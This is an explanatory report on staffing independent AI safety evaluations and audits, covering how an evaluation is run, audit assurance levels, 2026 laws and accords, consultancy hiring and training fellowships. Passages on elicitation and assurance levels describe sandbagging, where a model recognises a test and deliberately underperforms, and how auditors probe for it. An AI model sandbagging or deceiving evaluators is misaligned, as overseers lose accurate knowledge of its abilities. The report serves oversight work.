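# Recruiting machine learning engineers from outside the frontier labs for AI safety evaluation and audit

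## What AI assurance work is and why it needs more people

AI assurance is the work of assessing whether an AI system and its developer deserve trust, and reporting the findings. It matters most for the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models before release, but they have a financial interest in the results, so governments, customers and insurers have reason to want an independent assessment. That requires machine learning engineers who can train a model, test it and examine how it works internally. Most engineers known for these skills work for the frontier labs. Whether engineers in consultancies, other companies and universities could do this work depends on how many of them there are, how well they would do it, and who could pay them without compromising their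 independence.

Assurance includes evaluations and audits, which people often confuse. An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information the developer does not publish. For example, an evaluation might find that a model can write working attack code. An auditor would also check whether the company then followed its own release rules, and whether the model now in public use is the one the evaluators tested.

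Definitions of an AI audit vary. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a 2026 MIT Press book that defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. That definition does not mention private information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with nearly fifty authors, makes "deep, secure access to non-public information" a condition. The stricter meaning is more useful here, as an early case shows. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the labs, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

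### The course of one evaluation

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model could help someone carry out a novel cyberattack. The team first turns this into a question that a test can answer, such as whether the model, working alone, can find and exploit a flaw in a network it has never seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing down the question, metric and success threshold before any results come in, as is common in the sciences, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the outcome.

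An engineer then builds the tasks. For this threat, they might be small simulated networks, each with a planted weakness, plus a script that checks whether the model reached a hidden file. Much of this is ordinary software engineering. It is harder to make sure that a task measures hacking rather than something like luck in guessing file names, and that it resembles a real network closely enough for the result to apply outside the test. The tasks also have to stay secret, because a model that has trained on them will do well even if it is bad at hacking. As a precaution, the engineer can place a distinctive string, known as canary data, in the files. If a later model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the test.

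The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have had poor instructions, too little time or no means of running commands. So the engineer tries different prompts and computing budgets, and writes a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and try again. The team may ask the developer for a version without safety filters, to see what the model could do if the filters failed. It may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on similar problems. A team that skimps on elicitation will report a model as safer than it is. This step draws more directly than any other on experience of training models.

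A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team running an evaluation repeats every task, often at considerable expense. The team also has to notice when a machine crash has been recorded as a failed attempt. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations do not measure how much a model's answers vary.

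Each attempt leaves a transcript of the model's reasoning, commands and results, and somebody has to work out from it what happened, for example whether the model broke in or found the answer in a file that the engineer forgot to delete. There can be too much for people to read. After the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the small METR team used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000 on access to models. OpenAI had to raise the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The investigators still doubted whether their AI readers were giving them an accurate account. A routine test before release would normally produce less material than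 this inquiry, but it requires the same skill of checking one AI's reading of another's transcript.

The team then has to judge what the evidence supports. A low score is ambiguous if the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. An interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes how a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers could use that reasoning to identify a well-known evaluation and decide to do a mediocre job. Engineers look for signs of sandbagging in the written reasoning and in the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model and see whether its score jumps.

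Before publication, the developer can correct factual errors and ask the team to withhold sensitive details. The finding is usually modest. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a team with three weeks and ordinary query access "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The duration and type of access belong in the finding because a longer test with deeper access might have come out differently.

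### Who employs the people who do this

Third-party evaluators are organisations that evaluate or audit a developer's models and are separate from that developer. They include non-profits, of which METR is the best known, and government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Specialist firms also do this work, such as Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor that sells accredited AI assurance. Large consultancies and contractors do some of it too. Booz Allen, for example, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Brundage and colleagues also expect law firms, accounting firms and companies that test computer security to take part, often as subcontractors.

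An engineer counts as "outside the frontier labs" if they do not work at one of those labs when an evaluator recruits them. This includes people at banks, software companies, consultancies and universities. Former lab employees, such as the Anthropic employee Curi mentions who left to work at METR, are a more awkward case. Such a hire strengthens METR, but it draws on people the labs had already hired, and it raises questions about loyalty that hiring an engineer from a bank would not.

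### Four levels of assurance

The number of people an audit needs depends on how much the auditor accepts without checking. An accurate test of one model can still mislead about the company. For instance, the public product may have good safeguards while an internal model with wider permissions has few. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that rank audits by how many such errors they can rule out. At the two upper levels, the auditor also looks for deliberate deception.

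| Level | Duration | Main access | Who carries it out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal information | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; log samples; decision records; staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with subcontractors for fields such as security and biosafety | $1 million or more |
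| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Several accredited auditors with specialist teams | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus hardware checks and tamper-evident logs | Lead auditors, many subcontractors and probably government | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit resembles the cyberattack evaluation above, plus some document review and a few interviews, and a handful of capable engineers can do it. At AAL-2 the engineers also rerun a sample of the lab's own evaluations, search the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, and build statistical signatures that show whether the audited model is the deployed one. To rerun a lab's experiments, an auditor needs people who could plausibly have designed them, along with colleagues who can compare release checklists and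 decision records with what staff say in interviews.

AAL-3 adds research into how a model produces its answers internally (interpretability) and automated monitoring for training runs that the company has not disclosed. The engagement lasts for years, so its staff are not free to move to the next client. An AAL-4 audit would also need specialists in chips and cryptography, inspectors for unannounced visits, and perhaps staff with security clearances. The proposal compares the certainty of AAL-4 to that of arms control verification.

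Brundage and colleagues give no headcounts and attach "very high uncertainty" to their prices. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out audits or set standards for them, so they have an interest in the market they describe. Still, an audit that doesn't rely on the company's word would probably need at least as many skilled people as one that does. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was feasible immediately, AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. The immediate need is therefore for people who can carry out AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits.

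### Why demand rose in 2026

Legislators had tried to require outside audits before. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, traces the state proposals to California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act had an audit requirement when it began in 2025, but the requirement was removed before the governor signed the bill.

Illinois was the first state to succeed. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its two main duties for large AI companies are a framework for reducing risk and a yearly independent audit, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Auditors will measure each company against its own promises, which Irwin considers a fairly light requirement, but this may take more labour than it seems to. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, an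 AAL-1 audit can catch only glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and finding out whether staff follow the policies requires an AAL-2 audit. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a 2026 column under the name of Bramwell, complained that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

The Hugging Face incident then made the subject somewhat more urgent, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. It published a voluntary scheme for reporting such events. Curi notes that the scheme would bring in third-party auditors for the more complex cases. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a system of third-party audits. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI and Anthropic were hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a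 lab with access close to an employee's.

These pledges now have a deadline through an agreement with the White House. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. It contained no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on several. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for controls and reviews by company boards follow in January. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for a missed date. A company could also meet the deadline by signing a contract with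 a firm that has not yet found the engineers. Schellman sells audits, but its chief executive had already raised the fair question of who would audit the auditors in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026).

The most demanding proposal is Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. It would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Private bodies with authority to audit AI developers, which US bills call independent verification organisations, would see models in advance and could question the companies. A developer with one covered model would face about four engagements a year. If the rule applied to the six companies in the Accord, and each had one covered model, the total would be about twenty-four. An AAL-1 evaluation can last a few months, so one team might spend most of its year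 on one developer.

The Massachusetts bill's prospects are uncertain. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the Senate passed its version on 24 July, but the House version has no provisions on frontier AI. A conference committee has had the bill since 30 July and was still negotiating on 3 December. The bill dies with the session unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027.

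In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, under which third parties would audit how the largest AI companies monitor and reduce risk. For the largest frontier developers, auditors would also judge whether those practices are good enough, which is harder than checking whether a company keeps its promises. Irwin thought in November that the bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Trahan has since revised it, so far without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before release, and with a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would start only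 after 18 months. None of the three is law, but all would need similar engineers, whether in private organisations or in government.

### The reported shortage

Irwin says there are not enough people with the right skills to staff verification organisations for a regime as strong as the Massachusetts one, and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, a non-profit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but thought the challenge could be overcome with a concerted effort.

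Both people quoted know the field, and both work on building the profession they find too small. Neither quotation includes an estimate of the gap. Frazier also groups together two shortages that may need different remedies, since someone who reviews a company's decision records doesn't need to be able to fine-tune a model.

The complaint predates the 2026 laws. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quoted a comment from Anthropic that talent "is concentrated inside private AI labs", which reduces the capacity for independent evaluation. The agency also expected that strict independence rules would shrink the supply of auditors in the short term, while looser rules would increase it but somewhat lower the quality of audits.

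That problem has since worsened. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the leading labs. Recruits without such ties are therefore more valuable, and Brundage and colleagues suggest looking for them in universities. They argue that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the technical skills and could take part in audits after some extra training, with the additional income as an incentive.

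## The case for hiring through consulting firms

A consulting firm can supply a team that already works together, whereas professors and graduate students would mostly join an audit one at a time and fit it around their other duties. Supporters argue that these firms already employ many of the engineers that evaluators need, that managers there can assign them to a project, and that buying their time is faster than training new people. The client pays only for the length of the contract, and the firm hires and supervises the engineers and replaces any who leave.

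### From expert interviews to a study of consultancies

The idea grew out of the Peregrine Report, a 2025 collection of proposals for reducing AI risk. Maximilian Schons, a medical doctor who works on AI safety, led most of the interviews behind it. He and his collaborators spoke to 48 experts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the EU AI Office, several government safety institutes, METR, the think tank RAND and elsewhere. According to MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report*, a page on Schons's website, they asked which projects would do the most good over the next two years if money and talent were unlimited. The experts proposed 208 projects in eight domains, including technical research, international coordination and crisis preparation. The interviews began as groundwork for a retreat held by the non-profit Halcyon Futures, and the results later went to funders, including the OpenAI Foundation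 and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

The experts were asked to assume unlimited talent, but they kept bringing up a shortage of it. Schons writes in MxS's *Nepenthe*, his account of the follow-up study, that interviewees had ideas and funding for many promising projects but lacked engineers and researchers who could carry out difficult alignment and evaluation work. This suggests that people across the field feel the shortage. But he doesn't say how many of the 48 raised it, and some of them work for the labs that employ most of these engineers.

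The interviews led Schons to ask whether you could "simply buy this talent from existing IT consultancies". These firms employ millions of people and are spending heavily on AI. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a $3 billion plan at Accenture and a programme at Capgemini worth several billion euros. By comparison, MATS, a well-known training programme for AI safety researchers, has supported several hundred people since 2021. If a tiny share of consultants had the right skills, they could outnumber everyone MATS has trained.

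Coefficient Giving funded a study of whether consulting firms could supply engineers for this work. Schons and colleagues found 403 firms that offer machine learning consulting, estimated that these employ roughly 1,100 people with the right skills, and gave a few firms a short paid test. They concluded that consultancies are a viable way to expand AI assurance. The comparison with MATS makes the consultancies look slightly better than they should, because MATS applicants have already chosen to work on safety, while the engineers counted from LinkedIn profiles and their employers have not agreed to do so.

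### How a contract would work

A buyer first needs to find the right unit within the right firm. Schons and colleagues detected nobody with the required skills at 126 of the 403 firms, but at some others up to a fifth of the staff had them. They warn funders against treating consultancies as a uniform group. At a very large firm, most of the people who work on AI may build dashboards or connect existing models to a client's database, and few may ever have trained a model. A buyer would therefore do well to ask for a particular unit, and perhaps for named engineers, before discussing price.

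Next, the buyer defines the outcome specifically enough for a consultancy to quote a price. For example, a consultancy can quote for building thirty simulated networks, each with a planted weakness and an automatic check, and running a model twenty times on each, but it can't easily quote for "find out whether this model is dangerous". Schons and colleagues gave the companies they approached a comprehensive project description.

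Somebody also has to decide what is worth building. Even highly competent consultancies preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, who would specify the outcomes and take responsibility for the research direction. In the cyberattack evaluation described earlier, this person would choose the threat, set the threshold for success and judge whether a low score meant the model was incapable or had underperformed on purpose. The firm's engineers would build the networks, write the scaffold, repeat the runs and distinguish machine crashes from genuine failures.

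This division of labour is probably the most important limit on the idea. It lets a senior researcher direct more work than they could do alone, but the work still needs that researcher. It is unclear how many projects one person could direct at once. If METR or a government institute lent its senior staff to supervise contractors, those people would have less time for their own evaluations. Hiring consultants helps most if the field has more good evaluation plans than engineers to carry them out, as the Peregrine interviewees believed it does.

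Before committing to a project, the buyer runs a work trial, a short paid task to test whether the firm can do the job. In the study, at least two reviewers scored each application for competence, scale and maturity. Strong applicants then had an interview, and those that did well were offered a three-day trial at their usual rates. The trial required the equivalent of two people working full time. They had to adapt a published method for unlearning, which means making a model forget information, and add it to an existing research codebase. They posted daily updates, could ask questions in a shared chat channel, and handed over their code with a written report.

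Two independent machine learning researchers marked the results. Technical correctness counted for 40% of the score and experimental rigour for 25%, with smaller weights for the quality of the code and communication. Five of the eight firms earned at least a conditional recommendation. This step appeals to buyers because it takes about six person-days of work to discover that a firm isn't good enough, and it is much more informative than CVs and sales presentations.

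A firm that passes would move on to a project of about two months, which Coefficient Giving was to fund. Two engineers working full time for two months would work about 700 hours. At the hourly rates of the paid trials, their work would cost between $30,000 and $240,000, excluding the outside researcher and any computing. A team of consultants could therefore fit within the budget of an AAL-1 audit.

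Schons and colleagues report results from the three-day trials. A longer project would test other things, such as whether the engineers notice that the original plan was wrong. The trials also used published research code. To evaluate an unreleased model, a firm would first have to negotiate access with the lab, which could take longer than signing the contract with the funder.

Two months is enough to build a set of evaluation tasks or staff a short audit. A contract that short suits recurring work less well, such as the yearly audits in Illinois or the more frequent evaluations in the Massachusetts bill. When the contract ends, the consultants move to another client and take what they have learned about the lab's systems with them. An evaluator that needs the same people back would have to pay to reserve their time, and at some point hiring them might be cheaper.

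### Small firms without spare staff, large firms with minimum contracts

Recruiting consultancies proved difficult even with a funder ready to pay. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, 57 of which were not on their list of machine learning consultancies. They followed up at least twice, by email, web form, LinkedIn or personal introduction, and reached 47. Twenty applied, but twelve of these dropped out or were not selected. That left eight for the trial, about one in twelve of the companies approached. Part of that loss was deliberate, since reviewers rejected weak applicants. A larger budget or a better-known client might have drawn more replies.

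Small firms tended to say that they lacked capacity. The firms with fewer than 100 employees where the researchers were most confident of finding talent typically have about 50 employees, of whom three or four might qualify. Lending two of them to a safety project for two months would take away half of the firm's best engineers and perhaps delay work for a longtime customer.

Large firms had more people but wanted bigger contracts. A large firm spends about as much on legal review and account management for a contract with two engineers as for one with fifty, so a small research project may not be worth taking on.

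Schons and colleagues recommend careful scoping, a credible sponsor and, often, "smaller, faster contracting paths". These should help with small firms, because the owner can see from a precise plan whose time the project needs, and a reputable sponsor gives some assurance that more work will follow. But a smaller contract strengthens a large firm's objection. A funder could instead combine several projects into one agreement, or arrange terms in advance so that each new order needs little negotiation. The British government's online catalogue of digital suppliers works roughly this way. Its entries include *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* from Faculty, a London AI company now owned by Accenture, which offers public bodies risk assessments and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses).

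Medium-sized firms may be the easiest to work with. Schons and colleagues estimate that companies with 100 to 999 employees account for about a third of the talent. Such a company could spare two engineers more easily than a firm of 50 could, and might still care about a contract worth $200,000.

Consultants also have to compete with AI. They would mainly turn written specifications into working code, which AI agents have become much better at. Schons and colleagues gave the trial task to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and took both models' failure as a sign that good consultancies could deliver work that AI could not. But both models date from the summer of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the agents a funder could use now. A consultancy's engineers would presumably use those agents too.

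### Anthropic's partnership with Accenture

The largest attempt to buy evaluation from a consultancy began on 18 September 2026. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would evaluate and red-team its models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), and test their safeguards. Accenture's embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff. Anthropic expects them to check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents.

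Consultants are used to working in a client's offices with confidential information, so the format suits them. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which could help evaluators notice problems in ordinary office use that a laboratory test would miss. That knowledge is less obviously useful for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news. Together, the companies would spend an average of at least $400 million a year, or more than $350,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 qualified people in the 403 consultancies. Some of the money will presumably go on computing, software and training,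 and an expectation to invest is weaker than a signed budget. Even so, a contract of this size avoids the problem of minimum contract sizes, and the partnership is unlikely to fall short for lack of money.

Faculty leads the work, which fits the advice to look for the right unit within a large firm. It had done this kind of testing before Accenture bought it. Its spring 2026 job advert, *Technical Director of AI Safety*, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as clients for red teaming and technical testing. Faculty's researchers build evaluations of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI cited their work in the safety report for its o1 model. Faculty also helped the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute.

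Accenture gained this experience by buying Faculty, in a deal it announced in January and completed in March at an undisclosed price (Accenture, 2026). Faculty had more than 400 staff at the time, according to AI Spectrum India, but that figure covers the whole company, which also serves banks, retailers, energy companies and the armed forces, and not just the safety group. The same job advert describes a new post whose holder would "hire and build" a technical AI safety team of a calibre unmatched outside the labs. So a few months before the partnership, Faculty was still recruiting the people it would need to expand, probably from the same small pool as METR and the government institutes.

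That makes the partnership a weaker example of engineers being readily available. Accenture has hundreds of thousands of employees, yet it bought a specialist company and advertised for someone to enlarge that company's safety team. Accenture may well have other suitable engineers whom Faculty could bring in. Roughly 30,000 Accenture staff are to be trained on Claude under a commercial agreement that Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December, but they will learn to use a model for clients, and Schons and colleagues deliberately excluded people whose only experience is using models that others have built.

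The partnership also differs from the contract that Schons and colleagues tested, in which a philanthropic funder was the client and an independent researcher set the direction. Here the lab is the client, and Faculty has to set the direction itself, because an evaluator that took its research questions from Anthropic would be closer to an ordinary contractor. Faculty therefore needs senior people who can decide what to investigate, the kind of people the consultancies in the study preferred to get from outside. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, also notes that Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic's, which further complicates Faculty's independence.

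### Progress since September

When the companies announced the partnership, they had not settled many details, and no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named Accenture as one of the evaluators the lab was working with, alongside SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face. There is little public evidence so far of how many people Accenture has assigned to the work or what they have found.

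METR has moved faster. The October update was mainly about its team, which had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the lab's research.

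The comparison is somewhat unfair to Accenture, since METR had spent the previous year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports and already knew the company. Three months is also a short time to staff a five-year programme. But speed is the main argument for hiring through consultancies, and in this case a small non-profit with experienced staff published first. Accenture could provide useful evidence by disclosing how many engineers are on the project and how many came from its existing workforce, and by publishing an assessment that outsiders could compare with METR's.

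### Other consultancies and accounting firms

Other large firms besides Accenture could do this work. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, employs people with security clearances, which an AAL-4 audit might need. Schellman has experience certifying companies against a standard. Neither background guarantees that a firm has engineers who can fine-tune a frontier model or search its internal activity for signs of sandbagging, so a buyer would have reason to give these firms a work trial too.

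Auditors at large accounting firms know how to compare a company's records with what its staff say, which is a substantial part of an AAL-2 audit. Several of these firms also have big technology practices, and Schons and colleagues counted Deloitte, EY and PwC among the IT consultancies whose employees' CVs they used to calibrate their estimate.

The kind of subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues expect could ease both obstacles encountered in the study. A large firm could sign the contract with the lab, review the documents and manage the audit, then hire two or three engineers from each of several small consultancies for the technical tests. The small firms would not have to staff a whole audit, and the large firm would get a contract big enough to be worth taking. The large firm would still need someone senior enough to tell whether the subcontractors' results were right.

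## The case for recruiting and training individuals

Some people in the field would start by finding that senior person. They think the hardest parts of an evaluation are deciding what to test and whether to believe the result, and that a firm can't supply the judgement these decisions require by sending whichever engineers are free. They think evaluators have to choose people individually, for their judgement and commitment, and train those who lack experience.

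Judgement matters because no script can determine whether a test is close enough to the real threat to be informative. AI models are still poor at such decisions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of how well models can do the work of AI researchers. In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff applied their own standards, and the finding may not last because models improve quickly. For now, it suggests that AI can take over more of the coding in an evaluation than of the decisions about what to code.

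Commitment matters because a client can't easily detect careless work, such as elicitation that stopped a day too soon. Someone who worries about AI risk has a reason to keep trying, and may turn down a better offer from a lab. There is less evidence for this part of the argument, and many accountants and safety inspectors do careful work without a sense of mission.

### A call for engineers in 2021

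The search for ordinary software engineers began well before the current laws. Andy Jones (2021), who worked at Anthropic, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of engineers was holding back the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people working on AI safety mostly had to predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 gave them a system they could experiment on. The experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had worked on projects that large.

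Jones proposed that anyone who could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library should apply, as should anyone who could learn to do so with a month or two of effort. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into safety. In a reply to a reader, Jones estimated that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time work to learn machine learning.

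Many people wanted to try AI safety work. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, received about 500 applications for 30 places in a machine learning bootcamp, and told applicants it was turning away many who seemed "very promising and competent". Others had the skills but couldn't relocate. For example, Anthropic required its staff to work in person, which ruled out an experienced engineer who was raising a child and could only work part-time from home.

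Three of the five groups that Jones recommended were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. An engineer who took the advice in 2021 may well work at a frontier lab today and be among the people outside evaluators would most like to hire.

### What employers wanted

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts about the people safety teams needed. yams (a username), Carson Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do research, but are most useful as managers and communicators.

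An evaluation can use connectors, iterators and amplifiers. In the cyberattack example, a connector might ask whether skill on a small simulated network predicts success against a real one. An iterator would build the networks, see where the model got stuck and adjust the scaffold. An amplifier would keep the engineers, the outside specialists and the lab's lawyers working to the same schedule.

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
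|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a backlog of experiments and most wanted iterators, the people who would run them. Academics also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the labs did. A small organisation usually existed to pursue one connector's idea, so it had little use for a second connector. As organisations approached 20 staff, they needed managers.

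Some types are easier than others to find outside the field. yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire a connector from the general population, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a lot of time on it. Iterators were easier to find but could need six months or more of extra training. Organisations often hired amplifiers who had little experience of AI safety. About 18 months later, Ryan Kidd of MATS repeated the point on the podcast Into AI Safety, calling amplifiers the low-hanging fruit.

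This is good news for the parts of an audit that involve interviews, documents and subcontractors. For the technical tests, six months is a long time, and longer than Jones's estimate. The figure may be too pessimistic for an engineer who already trains models for a living, since it refers to the whole talent pool. The interviews also covered safety research in general, not just evaluation.

MATS held another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Technical teams still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. The main shortage was now senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations with money to spend were still hiring only people who needed little supervision.

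AI tools have made this worse for beginners. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI agents, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that colleagues later have to rewrite. Organisations expected that they would need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. This finding is more credible because MATS, which reported it, trains mostly early-career researchers and so had little to gain from reporting it.

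Because a bad hire sets a small team back, employers rely mainly on recommendations from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. An engineer at a bank is unlikely to have worked with anyone those employers trust. Professionals from other industries who try to enter the field have described long, demanding hiring processes. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

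### Fellowships, courses and volunteer work

Training programmes let outsiders meet people who can vouch for them. MATS is a full-time fellowship in which each participant does research under a mentor. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an intensive course in London that teaches people to build and train models, examine their inner workings and write evaluations.

| Programme | Length | Selection | Jobs |
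|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | 126 offers from 2,203 applications (5.7%) | About 80% of all alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 4 weeks, plus an optional first week | About 370 applications for 30 places (8%) | 4 of 29 were in hiring processes at the end |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 4 weeks, plus an optional first week | 27 starters from 571 applications (5%) | 6 of 26 had safety jobs lined up, all agreed before the course |

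The job figures aren't comparable because ARENA surveyed people on their last day, while MATS's figure covers people who had at least a year to find work. Neither programme reports what share went into evaluation, but ARENA says former participants have become engineers at METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator.

For the summer 2026 fellowship, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Housing, meals, travel and a research manager must bring the full cost per fellow well above $27,000. ARENA's report on its May course doesn't include a cost per participant.

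MATS's terms suit a recent graduate better than a working engineer. The stipend works out at about $65,000 a year, and few employers would hold a job open for three months. The process also takes time. Applications for the autumn 2026 round closed on 7 June, and MATS scheduled the fellowship to end on 4 December, less than four weeks before the deadline for the companies in the White House accord to hire outside auditors.

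MATS's selection process also disadvantages many engineers. Its largest track, for experimental research, scores applicants on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Machine learning engineering is half of the technical score, or 17.5 points out of 100. MATS then multiplies the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the projects they applied for. An engineer with full marks for research would lose 20 points, more than the total available for machine learning engineering. Of the 277 people who expressed interest in the compute infrastructure track, the nearest to ordinary engineering, only 6 received an offer from any part of the programme. The scoring formula makes sense for a research fellowship, but an evaluator that mainly needs people to build and run tests would probably choose different weights.

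ARENA tests programming directly, which should favour engineers. But it also looks for people likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general, and advertises mostly where such people will see it. In January, 7 of its 29 participants were software engineers. In May, when applications reached a record, only 1 of 26 was working as a software engineer, and 4 had more than a year's professional experience as one. Eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA had noticed a similar fall in 2025 and thought the cause might be the weight it gave to earlier engagement with safety. Selecting for commitment therefore favours people who have already found the field, while evaluators need more people who are new to it.

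Participants in ARENA's May course rated their confidence with evaluations at an average of 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They believed they could have learned the evaluations week's material on their own in about 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). Some asked ARENA for clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. These are self-assessments, but they fit the view that an engineer can pick up the tools quickly and needs much longer to develop judgement.

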